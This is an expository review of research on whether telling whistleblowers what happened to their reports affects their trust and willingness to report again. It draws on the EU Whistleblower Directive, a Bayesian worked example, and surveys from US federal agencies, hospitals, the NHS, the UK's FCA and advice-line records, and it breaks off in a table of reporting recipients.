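# Feedback to whistleblowers and its effect on trust and future reporting

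## What feedback is and why its absence might matter

A whistleblower, or reporter, is a current or former member of an organisation who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger there to someone who can act on it. The recipient is whoever receives the report, such as a manager, a company hotline, a regulator or sometimes a journalist. An official channel is a reporting route that the law or the employer has set up. Feedback is what the recipient later tells the reporter about what happened to the report.

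The recipient of a report often tells the whistleblower nothing. Many lawmakers and regulators believe this silence does harm, because whistleblowers who hear nothing decide that reporting is useless, and then either keep quiet the next time they see something wrong or take what they know to journalists. European Union law reflects a version of this belief. The belief is plausible, but it combines several claims that could be true or false separately.

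### One report, from receipt to closure

Suppose an engineer at a chemical plant writes to the environmental regulator on 1 March that the plant is altering its readings of what it pours into a river. On 5 March the regulator sends an acknowledgement, which confirms only that the report has arrived. A case officer then reads the report, compares it with the plant's permit and earlier filings, and in April demands the raw sensor data. This work is follow-up, meaning anything the recipient does about a report, whether or not the reporter learns of it.

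On 28 May the officer writes to tell the engineer that the regulator has opened a formal investigation and expects it to run into the autumn. This message is a progress update because it reports the stage of a case that is still open. Inspectors visit in July. In November the regulator fines the plant, closes the case, and sends the engineer final feedback, a last letter giving the steps it took, its reasons and the outcome. If the inspectors had found nothing wrong, the regulator could still have sent final feedback explaining why it closed the case without a fine.

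In this story, follow-up lasts eight months, and the engineer receives three messages. Without those messages, the engineer would have trouble telling the same investigation from a report that had been ignored. An engineer who still worked at the plant would probably notice the inspectors, but a former employee would not have that clue. A recipient can also send a prompt acknowledgement and a polite update without doing any work on the case.

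### The European rule

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), defines feedback as telling the reporter about "the action envisaged or taken as follow-up" and the grounds for it. Employers and public authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, though an authority with a justified reason may take six. Authorities must also tell the reporter the final outcome of any investigation the report triggered.

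This definition covers both progress updates and final feedback. A letter in the third month explaining why the employer has begun an internal enquiry would satisfy it. According to the preamble, a recipient that has not yet decided what to do should tell the reporter so and say what further feedback to expect.

The preamble consists of recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the lawmakers' reasons. In one, the European Union calls information about follow-up "crucial for building trust" in the system and says it "reduces the likelihood of further unnecessary reports or public disclosures". In another, it says lack of confidence in the effectiveness of reporting is one of the main things that discourage potential whistleblowers. The recitals give no evidence for these claims.

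The preamble lists "further reports" among the things that feedback should prevent, which is a little odd because it also describes underreporting as a problem. These concerns are compatible if a lack of feedback has two different effects. It could lead the engineer to send the same complaint about the river to another agency and to the plant's parent company. This is escalation, which means raising the same concern with another recipient, inside or outside the organisation. A lack of feedback could also lead the engineer to say nothing on discovering a cracked storage tank two years later.

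The Directive protects some people who go public after an official channel has failed them. Public disclosure means giving the information to journalists or publishing it oneself. A person who does this keeps the law's protection against retaliation if they had reported to a public authority, with or without telling the employer first, and no "appropriate action" followed within the time allowed for feedback. Inaction by the employer alone does not open this route. (Other routes exist, for instance where the reporter reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent, or that an authority is colluding with the wrongdoer.)

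The legal test is whether appropriate action was taken, and a reporter who hears nothing cannot tell whether it was. Under the recitals, the appropriateness of follow-up depends on objective criteria, and closing a case as clearly minor can be enough. So a regulator could investigate properly, tell the reporter nothing, and still have taken appropriate action, even though it had breached its duty to give feedback. A reporter who published in month four, convinced that nothing had been done, might then find that this ground for protection had never applied.

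Some of the authorities that work under these rules find them inadequate. In its submission to the European Commission's review of the Directive, the Network of European Integrity and Whistleblowing Authorities (NEIWA, 2026) passed on complaints from its members. One is that investigations often last longer than three to six months, but the Directive contains no duty to keep giving feedback after the first time. The proposed remedy is regular feedback throughout the investigation, followed by its results. NEIWA also passed on a request for more time, up to a year, to give feedback in extremely complex cases. Another complaint is that the definition of follow-up is so broad that virtually anything a recipient does after receiving a report counts.

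NEIWA also observes that employees do not trust many of the existing channels. It lists "perceived ineffectiveness of follow-up procedures" among the common problems, along with fear of retaliation and not knowing that the channels exist. These authorities know the subject first-hand, but they mostly meet people who reported and know much less about those who decided not to.

### Three claims

The belief about silence contains at least three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

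One claim is that people who hear nothing back after reporting a concern are less likely to report new ones. The same may be true of colleagues who hear how the report went. The natural test is to compare people who heard back with people who did not, and count how many in each group report the next problem they meet. This is difficult, partly because many people come across serious wrongdoing only once in their career or never.

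Showing that silence leads to public disclosure requires more than cases in which whistleblowers heard nothing and then contacted a journalist. It also requires knowing how many heard nothing and never contacted one, and how many received a full answer, disliked it, and went public anyway.

**Feedback raises trust even when the outcome disappoints.** This may be the most important claim for an agency that receives reports, since some cases will always end without the result the reporter hoped for. If only good news builds trust, a reporter who gets a letter saying the case was closed for lack of evidence might trust the agency no more than if it had said nothing, and possibly less.

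One of the three claims can be true when another is false. Silence cannot lead the same person to give up on reporting altogether and to call a journalist at the same time. A survey by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority might find that whistleblowers dislike silence, but that would not show whether any of the claims is true.

### Futility

The most direct theory is that silence after a report leads people to believe that reporting will change nothing (a futility belief), so they stop reporting.

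The belief that speaking up is futile is common. The Canadian Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner's *The Sound of Silence* (2016) cites a survey of federal public servants that asked people why they had taken no action over harassment and similar behaviour. Of those who answered, 54% thought that speaking up would make no difference and 45% feared reprisal. Frances Milliken and two colleagues interviewed 40 employees of knowledge companies and found that most had concerns they had not raised with their supervisors, according to NYU Stern's *Research in the News*. The belief that it would make no difference came third among their reasons. The two studies asked different questions of different people, so it is not surprising that futility ranked differently.

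Neither result shows where the belief that reporting is futile comes from. Someone who has never reported cannot have learned it from silence after their own report. They might have learned it from a colleague's experience or from years of watching management ignore smaller things, or they might be pessimistic by temperament. For the theory to hold, silence must lead to the belief, and the belief must affect behaviour. These figures bear only on the second link.

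A sense of futility also affects reporting differently from fear. UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* describes research finding that speaking up and holding back are distinct and only weakly correlated. In that research, speaking up depends on whether people think they will have an impact, while holding back depends on whether they feel safe. If this is right, feedback could bring in more reports from people who doubted the point of reporting but do little for people who are afraid.

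*Encouraging Voice Over Time*, Rosen's review of research on how managers respond when employees speak up, finds that employees speak up more after a manager takes up their idea and less after a manager rejects it, as the futility theory predicts. But Rosen notes that researchers have studied what happens after the response much less than what makes people speak the first time. Most of this work also concerns suggestions for improvement, where the worst outcome is usually that a good idea goes to waste. When a manager rejects a concern about something like a poisoned river, the problem remains.

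### Exit and voice

When an organisation lets people down, they can leave, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change things, which he called voice. His 1970 book treated voice as requiring time, effort and sometimes money, and exit as generally requiring none of these, unless loyalty made leaving hard.

Hirschman (1980) revised that comparison for matters of public interest in an essay that takes its main title, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, from the book. Customers go elsewhere if a firm's food starts to taste worse, but some of them protest if it is a health hazard. He argues that this happens because striving for a public good is hard to separate from having it: taking part in a movement for a policy is "the next best thing to having that policy". For some people, some of the time, the effort of speaking up becomes a reward rather than a burden.

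A reporter has already chosen voice. Silence makes voice through that channel look useless, and the reporter can resign, stay but stop using the channel, or take the complaint to somebody else, perhaps eventually a journalist. Public disclosure combines exit from the official channel with a louder use of voice. Hirschman's argument suggests that the graver the public danger, the more people will keep looking for a recipient who answers, while the futility theory by itself suggests that they will give up. Both may be right about different people and different concerns, so an average over all reporters would hide most of this variation.

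Hirschman points out that an organisation gets rich, detailed information from people who use voice but learns almost nothing from those who exit silently. An agency whose reporters have given up sees only a falling number of reports, which it could easily take as good news.

### Procedural justice

According to procedural justice theory, people judge how a decision was made as well as the decision itself. This is the main reason to expect that feedback builds whistleblowers' trust even when the decision goes against them.

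A survey by the Ethics Resource Center, which JD Supra summarises, looked at how employees judge their companies' ethics investigations. They judged fairness less by the outcome than by whether the process seemed fair, and those who reported misconduct could be satisfied with the process without knowing the outcome. Those who thought the process fair and neutral also thought better of their employer, and may have been more willing to report again. The effect was weaker for sexual harassment, violence and discrimination, and satisfaction with the process gave less comfort to people who felt threatened at work.

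This helps recipients that cannot disclose outcomes, for example because of secrecy laws. This evidence suggests that a regulator might build some trust by describing how it handles cases and saying when it has closed one. But the evidence is only correlational. People who already like their employer may rate its investigations as fair for that reason, in which case trust would be causing the perceived fairness and feedback would have no effect.

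King (2015) reached a similar expectation in *Voice Resilience*, a master's thesis in psychology, by treating a suggestion as part of an exchange. An employee who offers one has given the organisation something and, by the norm of reciprocity, should get something back. If the organisation does not adopt the suggestion, an adequate explanation might keep the exchange going. King counted an explanation as adequate only if it was both specific and sensitive. On this view, silence is the worst reply because the reporter gets nothing in return.

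### How much should silence matter? A worked example

None of these theories predicts how large the effect of silence should be. A small calculation with invented numbers can illustrate it for an idealised reporter who treats silence only as evidence and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability.

Suppose a reporter starts out 60% confident that an agency acts on reports. An agency that does not act is always silent. One that does act may also stay silent because of workload, habit or law, and in this example it does so 70% of the time. Out of 100 such agencies, 60 act, and 42 of those stay silent. The other 40 do not act, and all of them stay silent. That makes 82 silent agencies, of which 42 act, so a reporter who hears nothing should now be 42/82, or about 51%, confident that the agency acts.

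Now let acting agencies stay silent only 10% of the time. Six acting agencies are silent alongside the same 40 idle ones, and confidence drops to 6/46, about 13%. If acting agencies are always silent, the reporter expected silence either way, has learned nothing, and stays at 60%. In general, with *s* for the share of acting agencies that stay silent:

confidence after silence = 0.6*s* / (0.6*s* + 0.4)

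Suppose next that the same person discovers a new problem. Reporting it brings a benefit of 10 if the agency acts and a burden of 4 either way. Reporting again is worthwhile only if the person is more than 40% confident that the agency will act, since 40% of 10 is 4.

| How often an acting agency stays silent | Confidence after silence | Average net gain from reporting again |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 2.0 |
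| 70% | 51% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 13% | −2.7 |

The same silence leaves one reporter willing to come back and drives another away, and all that differs between them is what they expected to hear. The tipping point is at about 44%. If acting agencies are silent less often than that, a single silence stops the reporter. Above it, silences can still add up. With acting agencies silent 70% of the time, a second unanswered report takes confidence down to about 42% and a third to about 34%, which is below the line. (This treats each silence as independent. If the agency simply has a policy of never replying, the later silences say nothing that the first did not.)

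An agency loses more trust by breaking a promise of feedback than by never making one. When it promises to reply, it is telling reporters that they will hear if it acts. Those who believe the promise are in the bottom row of the table, where an unanswered report lowers their confidence by 47 points. Without the promise, their confidence might have fallen by nine points or not at all. Rosen describes a similar effect in research on other workplace promises. When a manager delays a promised raise or promotion, the employee trusts the manager less and may come to feel that contributing ideas is pointless. Part of that reaction comes from feeling undervalued, which the calculation leaves out, so a broken promise could well reduce trust by more than the table shows.

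Under the Whistleblower Directive, every recipient it covers in effect promises feedback within three months. Silence in month four is strong evidence of neglect if most recipients meet that deadline, but weak evidence if everyone knows that most miss it.

A reporter can't learn whether an agency acts from a message it would send either way. The calculation so far assumed that idle agencies never write, so any reply would prove that the agency acts. Real idle agencies do send replies, even if only automatic ones. If both kinds of agency automatically acknowledge every report, an acknowledgement leaves the reporter's confidence at 60%, though it usefully confirms that the report arrived. A progress update saying "your report is under review" is no better if every reporter gets one. An update is informative when acting agencies are more likely to send it. If they send one 90% of the time and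 idle agencies 50%, receiving it raises confidence to 73% and not receiving it lowers confidence to 23%. The most informative messages are those that an idle agency would find hard to write, such as a case officer's question to the engineer about a particular date in the sensor log, which shows that somebody has read the report.

Reporters who stop after silence are acting reasonably. In the bottom row, 40 of the 46 silent agencies are idle, and a person who stops reporting to them saves some trouble. The harm is that the other six, which do act, also lose their reporters. This harm grows if reporters overestimate how often acting agencies reply. Suppose they think that such agencies stay silent 10% of the time, but a secrecy law unknown to them keeps every agency silent. Then all 60 agencies that act will lose their reporters. An agency in that position could protect itself by explaining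 beforehand that it cannot reply, which would move its reporters to the top row, but an idle agency has every reason to give the same explanation.

To include public disclosure in the calculation, suppose the reporter also knows a journalist. Going to the journalist is riskier, so it counts as a loss of 8, but it leads to action 90% of the time. This option is worth 1 on average, so the agency is worth more only while the reporter's confidence in it stays above 50%. A reporter with 51% confidence narrowly prefers the agency, while one with 13% confidence goes to the journalist but would have given up without that option.

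### What the calculation leaves out

The idealised reporter has no feelings about silence, but a real one may have risked a career to write the letter and may take the lack of an answer as an insult. Anger could lead someone to contact a journalist when a calm estimate of the odds would not. It could also persist even after a good explanation arrives a year late, whereas the idealised reporter would revise their estimate upwards at once.

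The calculation also leaves out duty and the reward Hirschman describes from acting in the public interest. Some people report because they think it is right, whatever they expect to come of it. If the act of reporting has a value of 3 in itself, reporting again is worthwhile whenever confidence exceeds 10%, so the reporter with 13% confidence, who stopped in the table, would now continue. But a sense of duty to colleagues can discourage reporting. The Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner cites experiments by Dungan, Waytz and Young in which people primed to think about fairness were more willing to report wrongdoing than people primed to think about loyalty.

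The calculation includes fear of reprisal in a fixed cost of 4, but silence may change that cost. A reporter who hears nothing does not know whether the agency has contacted the employer, or whether a manager has guessed who wrote the letter. If months of not knowing raise the expected cost of another report from 4 to 7, reporting is worthwhile only when confidence in the agency is above 70%. The reporter whose confidence stayed at 60% despite the silence would then stop reporting too.

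## Surveys of employees and of people who have reported

Regulators hear little from employees who see wrongdoing and keep quiet. Researchers can reach these employees by surveying a whole workforce, and ask whether they thought reporting was useless or feared the consequences. The US Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), a federal agency that hears civil servants' appeals and studies the civil service, ran large surveys of this kind in 1992 and 2010.

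### Futility and fear in the US government

In the autumn of 1992, MSPB sent questionnaires to a random sample of 20,851 federal employees, and 13,432 of them (64%) replied. According to MSPB's *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993), 18% had seen or had direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity in the previous 12 months. Half of them had reported it. Of the roughly 1,200 who had not, 59% had kept quiet because they thought nothing would be done, and 33% because they feared reprisal.

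The belief that reporting would achieve nothing was also the most common reason for not reporting in MSPB's 1983 survey. Between 1983 and 1992, the share of witnesses who reported rose from 30% to 50%, even though the share of reporters who complained of reprisals or threats also rose, from 24% to 37%. If fear had been the main deterrent, reporting should have fallen as reprisals increased. But two surveys nine years apart are weak evidence about causes, and Congress strengthened legal protection for whistleblowers in 1989.

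MSPB surveyed the workforce again between July and September 2010, when about 42,000 of the 71,970 employees it approached replied (58%). It asked all of them what would be important to them in deciding whether to report an illegal or wasteful activity. MSPB's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) gives these results:

| Consideration | Share calling it important |
|---|---|
| The activity might endanger lives | 97% |
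| It was serious in terms of cost to the government | 92% |
| Something would be done to correct it | 90% |
| It was a serious ethical violation, though cheap | 82% |
| The recipient would keep the reporter's identity confidential | 80% |
| The wrongdoers would face punishment | 71% |
| The reporter would have protection from any reprisal | 62% |
| Management would recognise the good deed | 34% |
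| The reporter could receive a cash award | 16% |

MSPB also asked employees to imagine seeing wrongdoing the next day and to rate how much each of 21 concerns would affect their decision whether to report it. The most common concern was whether they had enough proof (74%). The belief that nothing would be done came fourth (54%). Fewer employees worried about suspension, demotion or dismissal (37%) or about some form of retaliation not on the list (39%).

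MSPB concluded from these answers that whether the agency would act mattered more to employees than any fear of unpleasant consequences for themselves. The figures support only a weaker claim, because the list of 21 concerns divided fear into about ten separate items, including a bad appraisal, a lost promotion and sour relations with co-workers. An employee who feared only one of these would count toward only one of the percentages, so the share who feared at least one could well be above 54%. The finding that 80% wanted confidentiality also weakens the conclusion, since MSPB itself describes avoiding angry colleagues and managers as the clearest reason for wanting it.

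Only 11% of the people who answered in 2010 had seen wrongdoing in the previous year, so most were also imagining a situation they had not recently been in. The 1992 figures of 59% and 33% are better evidence on this point because they come from people who had kept quiet. Even so, those people were explaining their silence afterwards, and it is easier to say "nothing would have been done" than to admit "I was afraid".

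MSPB did not compare employees who had heard back about an earlier report with those who had not. Its results show that the belief that reporting is futile is common in a large workforce, as the Canadian survey of public servants also found, but they do not link that belief to hearing nothing back. From these results, MSPB still drew advice about feedback. It advised managers who find no wrongdoing to tell the reporter that they took the allegation seriously, explain their conclusion, and say that coming forward was right. It said managers who do find wrongdoing should tell the reporter what they did about it, as far as the law permits. It warned that an employee who feels ignored might not come forward next time. The advice is sensible, but MSPB based it on judgement about how people react and did not test it.

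These surveys are even less useful for determining whether an agency's silence leads to public disclosure. In 2010, 0.6% of employees who had seen wrongdoing told the news media, up from 0.2% in 1992. The 2010 figure represents about 30 of the survey's 42,000 respondents. A workforce survey would have to be much larger to include enough of these people to compare those whose agency replied with those whose agency did not.

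More recent federal figures mostly concern fear. MSPB surveyed employees again in 2016 and 2021 for its *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices*, which tracks practices the law forbids, including retaliation. The share who perceived retaliation for whistleblowing rose from 8.1% in 2010 to 14.3% in 2016, then fell to 6.5% in 2021, according to Government Executive's *Feds Reported ‘Notable Levels’ of Perceived Banned Personnel Practices in 2021* (2023).

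In August 2025 the government's personnel office cancelled its annual survey of federal employees. The Partnership for Public Service (2026), a nonprofit, then ran its own survey, which reached about 11,000 employees in November and December 2025 (Washington Technology, *Survey of 11,000 feds underscores ‘layer cake of trauma’*, 2026). In that survey, 22.5% were confident that they could report a suspected violation of the law without retribution. The figure in the official 2024 survey was 71.9%, according to the press report *Federal workforce unhappy, disengaged, new survey finds* (2026).

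The change of organiser and respondents may explain some of that fall, but probably not all of it. Futility ranked above fear in 1992, but may therefore no longer do so in the same workforce. If feedback mainly counters a sense of futility, it could become less useful to an agency when staff feel less safe.

### Feedback as a barrier in hospitals

Hospital staff file incident reports on events such as a patient's fall or a wrong dose. Many file often enough to learn what happens after a report, which makes them a useful group for studying the effects of getting no response.

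Evans, Berry and colleagues (2006), in *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting*, surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses at six hospitals in South Australia between late 2001 and mid-2003. They listed 19 possible reasons for not reporting and asked staff how far each one deterred them. Lack of feedback was the most common deterrent in both professions, with 57.7% of doctors and 61.8% of nurses agreeing that it deterred them. The next most common among doctors were that the form took too long (54.2%) and that the incident seemed too trivial (51.2%). Among nurses, the next were believing that near misses were not worth reporting (49.0%) and forgetting to report when the ward was busy (48.1%).

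This evidence is more direct than anything in the federal surveys because the staff themselves named missing feedback as a deterrent. Yet nurses, who complained of it slightly more than doctors, were also much more likely to have ever filed a report (89% against 65%). This is partly unavoidable, because people have to report before they can notice that nobody replies. Complaints about feedback can therefore be widespread among people who keep reporting.

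*Attitudes of doctors and nurses towards incident reporting*, a study of 14 medical and 19 nursing staff from three public hospitals in Adelaide, attributes nurses' more frequent reporting to culture. Nurses worked under directives and protocols and reported out of habit, while doctors preferred to deal with incidents among themselves. Both groups faced barriers that included inadequate feedback, lack of time and poor processes. The nurses might have reported even more if they had received feedback. But where a protocol requires staff to file a form, they may file it whether or not they think it is useful, which would make the effect of missing feedback hard to see.

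Evans and colleagues did not find fear of discipline to be a major barrier to reporting, but they warn that staff may have given socially acceptable answers even though the survey was anonymous. The reporting system also gave reporters statutory immunity, which people who accuse an employer of fraud rarely have, so the low ranking of fear in these hospitals probably doesn't apply to whistleblowing in general. The researchers chose the wards for a controlled study rather than at random, and this survey provided the study's baseline measurements.

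### Would NHS staff speak up again?

Workers in England's National Health Service (NHS) can take a concern to a Freedom to Speak Up guardian, someone whose role is to help staff raise problems. Guardians ask people who have done so whether they would speak up again. The National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026) has the answers since 2019/20, of which these are a selection:

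| Year to March | Answers | Yes | No | Maybe | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4,455 | 85.3% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| 2022 | 5,939 | 85.3% | 2.9% | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| 2024 | 8,441 | 79.8% | 2.7% | 9.0% | 8.5% |
| 2026 | 10,387 | 75.9% | 2.8% | 7.0% | 14.3% |

The share who say yes has fallen by more than nine points in six years. The share who say no has stayed close to 3%, while "don't know" has more than doubled. This looks more like growing doubt than a decision never to report again, and the Bayesian reporter in the earlier calculation would feel such doubt after one or two uninformative silences. But respondents were not asked for their reasons, and bad treatment by a manager could produce the same answer.

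Other NHS evidence suggests that confidence in the response is part of the problem. *Speaking up annual data report published* (2025), from the National Guardian's Office, shows that the guardians handled a record number of cases in 2024/25, while confidence that organisations would address concerns declined. The office's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) shows that the "raising concerns" score in the NHS Staff Survey also fell the following year, with fewer staff feeling safe to speak up or confident that their concerns would be addressed.

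The number of cases rose from 16,199 in 2019/20 to 38,158 in 2024/25, then fell by 1% to 37,770. Cases should have dropped more if a loss of confidence simply stopped people reporting, but a larger and better-known network of guardians could easily explain the rise, whatever was happening to confidence. The share of cases involving patient safety or quality fell from 23% in 2019/20 to 17.5% in 2025/26, while workers' own safety or wellbeing now features in 41%. Many of these cases are not whistleblowing in the sense of warning about a danger to the public.

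The high share of yes answers also calls for caution, because guardians obtained an answer in only 27.5% of cases in 2025/26, the same proportion as in 2019/20. The National Guardian's Office's *Speaking up data* explains that guardians gather the information themselves and submit it every quarter without identifying anyone. A worker who stopped dealing with the guardian partway through is presumably less likely to answer, and one who liked the guardian may say yes out of courtesy. If the people who heard nothing are missing from the figures, speaking up will look like a better experience than it is.

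This is selection bias, which occurs when the people studied differ systematically from those left out. It affects the level of the figures more than their trend, because the proportion of cases with an answer is the same at the start and end of the series. The trend may soon end, however, because the office is closing. Its responsibilities are moving to healthcare providers, with oversight by the Care Quality Commission, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report 2025/26 laid before Parliament* (2026).

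### The Financial Conduct Authority's survey

Surveys of people who have reported to a regulator are rarer and far smaller than surveys of employees. The best documented is by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms and received 1,041 whistleblower reports in the year to March 2022. In January 2022 it invited 68 recent reporters to complete a 25-question online questionnaire. Twenty-one completed it, a response rate of 31%, and three others answered part of it. Some respondents also gave more detail by telephone.

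The FCA picked people who had dealt with different members of its whistleblowing team and who should have received regular progress updates. The 68 had therefore probably had more contact with the regulator than most whistleblowers, around a third of whom stay anonymous, which makes their unhappiness more significant.

In the FCA's *Whistleblowing qualitative assessment survey 2022* (2023), the most common reason respondents gave for going to the FCA was that their employer had ignored an internal complaint. Thirteen gave this reason, and eight said that they had left the firm and had no other channel. (They could choose more than one reason.) Being ignored once did not stop these 13 people from reporting again, and may even have prompted them to escalate. But the survey covered only people who had gone to the FCA, so it doesn't show how many employees gave up after their firm ignored them.

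Most respondents thought that the team had explained confidentiality well, but nine of the 19 who answered said that it had not explained well how the report would progress. The FCA interpreted the answers generously, as showing that respondents were satisfied with its initial communication.

Seventeen respondents to the FCA's 2022 whistleblowing survey had accepted the offer of progress updates. Ten of them found the updates "not at all reassuring", according to FIN's *FCA publishes report on 2022 whistleblowing survey*, a summary by a financial news site. Respondents complained that the updates lacked substance and did not tell them whether the FCA was investigating. By that description, a regulator that was doing nothing could have sent the same messages. The updates apparently gained the FCA little trust.

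Nine respondents had received final feedback, and eight of the nine were dissatisfied. The other 12 were still waiting. Some of those who had heard the result said that the FCA had brushed their concerns aside, with no explanation and no opportunity to discuss them. They had expected a report setting out what the regulator had done. (The FCA has a legal duty to keep information about firms confidential, which limits what it can say.)

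Despite their dissatisfaction, nine of the 21 said they would definitely report to the FCA again, and six said they definitely would not. The remaining six gave neither answer. If the simplest version of the futility theory were right, very few of them would have been willing to report again. Some may have felt a duty to report, and others may have had nowhere better to go, since they described the FCA as a "listener of last resort".

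The FCA did not publish how the nine and the six divide between people who had received final feedback and people who were still waiting. That comparison would be useful, but with groups of nine and 12, it would be suggestive at best.

### Was the FCA really doing nothing?

Many respondents believed that the FCA had not investigated or had taken no action. The FCA says that about a third of the cases it had received and closed since January 2022 led to action. It sees a direct connection between its limited feedback and the belief that it has not acted, so it promised fuller final feedback.

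The FCA's own figures make it doubtful that the respondents were wrong and that better letters would have corrected them. Of the 1,041 reports from the previous year, three had led to significant action by 20 April 2022 and 96 to lesser action. Another 99 had informed the FCA's work without any direct action, and 801 were still under assessment. The supervisory cases the FCA closed that year had taken 12.25 months on average. Someone who reported in the summer of 2021 and answered the survey in January would most likely have had an open case and no action to hear about yet.

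About a third of closed cases led to action, so about two-thirds did not. The FCA says that it could not act directly or immediately on 60% of the cases it closed in the year to March 2022, for example because it had too little information or found no regulatory issue. Many whistleblowers who believed that the FCA had done nothing about their concern could therefore have been right, at least in the sense that it took no step against the firm.

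The FCA also uses "action" broadly, to cover not only enforcement and restrictions on a firm but also writing to a firm, visiting it or asking it to confirm that it follows the rules. In one example, the FCA told a small firm to correct the loan rates on its website. A respondent who complained of "no real consequences" for wrongdoers may have meant something more severe. If three of the nine cases with final feedback, or a third, had led to action, at least two of those three reporters would have been dissatisfied even though the FCA had acted, because only one of the nine respondents was not dissatisfied. It is impossible to say whether they had never learned of the action or had learned of it and thought it too weak.

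Some of the apparent delay also has an innocent explanation. The FCA may approach the matter indirectly to protect a reporter who still works at the firm, so that the firm does not guess the reason for the questions. The FCA also keeps a case open until the firm has finished putting things right. A progress update saying that the firm was now making changes could do the most good at this stage.

### Grant Thornton's interviews

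The UK government commissioned broader research from the accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton, published as *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025). Between September and December 2023, the firm reviewed 67 publications, ran six focus groups, and interviewed 14 whistleblowers, eight employers and 13 representatives of "prescribed persons", the regulators and other bodies that the law designates to receive reports.

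Some of the whistleblowers complained that a regulator had sent them only an acknowledgement. They had generally expected it to have a duty to investigate and to protect them from retaliation, but several regulators said they had no power to do one or the other. One whistleblower thought a regulator's apparent lack of response could look like help with a cover-up. That goes further than believing that reporting is futile, because a person who suspects the regulator of complicity has a reason to avoid it altogether and perhaps to expose it.

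Several regulators said they kept up regular contact if the reporter wanted it, while one said it generally had no further interaction after receiving a report. Whether a reporter in Britain hears back therefore depends partly on which regulator covers the industry. One regulator thought that people generally accepted that it might not be able to resolve their concerns. None of the whistleblowers' accounts suggests much acceptance, but the regulator deals with many more reporters than Grant Thornton could interview.

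Most of the 14 whistleblowers agreed that the consequences of speaking up had not been worth it. The great majority of the reasons given by them and in the literature were harms to the person who reported, such as lost jobs and earnings, legal threats, damaged health, and being shunned by colleagues. A kind letter from the regulator would not have repaired most of what they described. Only a few reasons concerned whether reporting works, including a comment that blowing the whistle is "pointless" and the lack of an effective route for raising concerns. This emphasis among people who had been through a bad case is nearly the reverse of MSPB's ranking, in which civil servants imagining a report put more weight on whether it would work.

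A few would report again regardless. One had lost a previous job after blowing the whistle and still made disclosures at the next employer. Another said they would go to the press first next time. This is the only statement in these surveys that matches the claim about public disclosure, and the researchers do not give the person's reasons.

Grant Thornton gives no percentages because it chose interviewees for the variety of their experience, not as a representative sample. It found the whistleblowers through campaigning organisations and among people who had shown an interest in taking part, and it says that reporters whose concerns were quietly resolved are hard to find. Its researchers Harris, Morris and colleagues list feedback to reporters among suggested minimum standards for employers in *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework*. The suggestion came from participants and publications,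 and nobody assessed what it would cost or achieve.

### From answers to behaviour

People who have reported wrongdoing can tick "definitely would report again" without risk, but actually reporting again may take months and end their careers. The answer "definitely would not" is just as hard to interpret. It can be a prediction, but it is also the strongest complaint the questionnaire allows, and someone still angry about the last case might report anyway after finding a colleague stealing from pensioners.

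A study could check this by following the same people for some years to see who reports again. The NHS figures can't be used for this because the guardians pass them on without names. The FCA could in principle follow reporters who leave contact details, but 21 people would make only a handful of later reports.

With so few respondents, chance alone makes the FCA's results very uncertain. Nine of the 21 respondents (43%) said they would definitely return, but even if the 21 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be between about a quarter and two-thirds. Non-response widens the range further. The share among all 68 people invited could be as low as 13% if none of the 47 who did not complete the survey would return, or as high as 82% if all of them would.

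People with a grievance against an organisation are often the most willing to answer a survey about it, which would make the FCA look worse than it is. But reporters who have given up on the FCA may not answer its emails, and their absence would make it look better. The survey provides no way to tell which effect is larger. For the same reason, the gap between the NHS's 76% and the FCA's 43% does not show that guardians treat reporters better than the FCA does. The two bodies deal with different concerns and reached their respondents in different ways.

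Separating dissatisfaction with feedback from dissatisfaction with the outcome is harder still. Suppose a regulator closes two people's reports without action. It sends one person a page explaining what staff checked and why they stopped, and the other a single line saying that the case is closed. Because the outcome is the same, any difference in their willingness to report again would be due to the feedback. None of these surveys makes that comparison. The FCA says that eight of the nine people who received final feedback were dissatisfied with "the outcome they had received", which could mean the decision, the feedback or both.

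People's reasons for not returning to the FCA included complaints about both feedback and outcomes. "No idea what has been done" and "no report of the outcome" concern feedback, while "No actions were undertaken by the FCA" concerns the outcome, or what the respondent believed it to be. The FCA interpreted all of these as complaints that it had failed to act, but respondents who did not know what it had done were not claiming that it had done nothing.

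Fuller feedback would address the first kind of complaint but could strengthen the second. If about two-thirds of closed cases end without action, an honest letter will often confirm what the reporter suspected.

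## Records of how reporters move from one recipient to the next

Records of successive attempts to report show whether reporters, after each response, went back to the same manager, tried somebody else or stopped. They are therefore a better test than surveys of the claim that reporters go to journalists because they get no response.

### An advice line's files

The most detailed records come from Public Concern at Work, a British charity that advises people on how to raise concerns about their workplace but does not investigate the concerns itself. Its advisers take notes on every call in case the person rings again, and each file becomes a rough chronology of whom the caller told and what happened next.

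*Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) draws on 1,000 of these files. To avoid live cases, the researchers started with December 2010 and worked back to August 2009. Two people independently coded the same 90 files and discussed their disagreements until a final batch of ten produced none. For each of a caller's first four attempts to raise the concern, the researchers coded the recipient, how management treated the caller, and what the caller thought had happened to the wrongdoing.

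In 132 files, the caller intended to speak up but had not done so. The other 868 people had raised their concern at least once, 484 at least twice, 142 at least three times and 22 four times. That makes 1,516 attempts, of which 80.7% were internal, 16.6% went outside the organisation and 2.7% went to a union.

An earlier report on the same files, Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich's *Whistleblowing* (2013), gives the number of attempts for each recipient. (Its total is two lower.)

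| Recipient | First attempt | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line manager | 447 | 68 | 5 | 0 |
| Higher management | 195 | 159 | 22 | 2 |
| The wrongdoer | 61 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Specialist channel, such as audit or a hotline | 37 | 48 | 20 | 2 |
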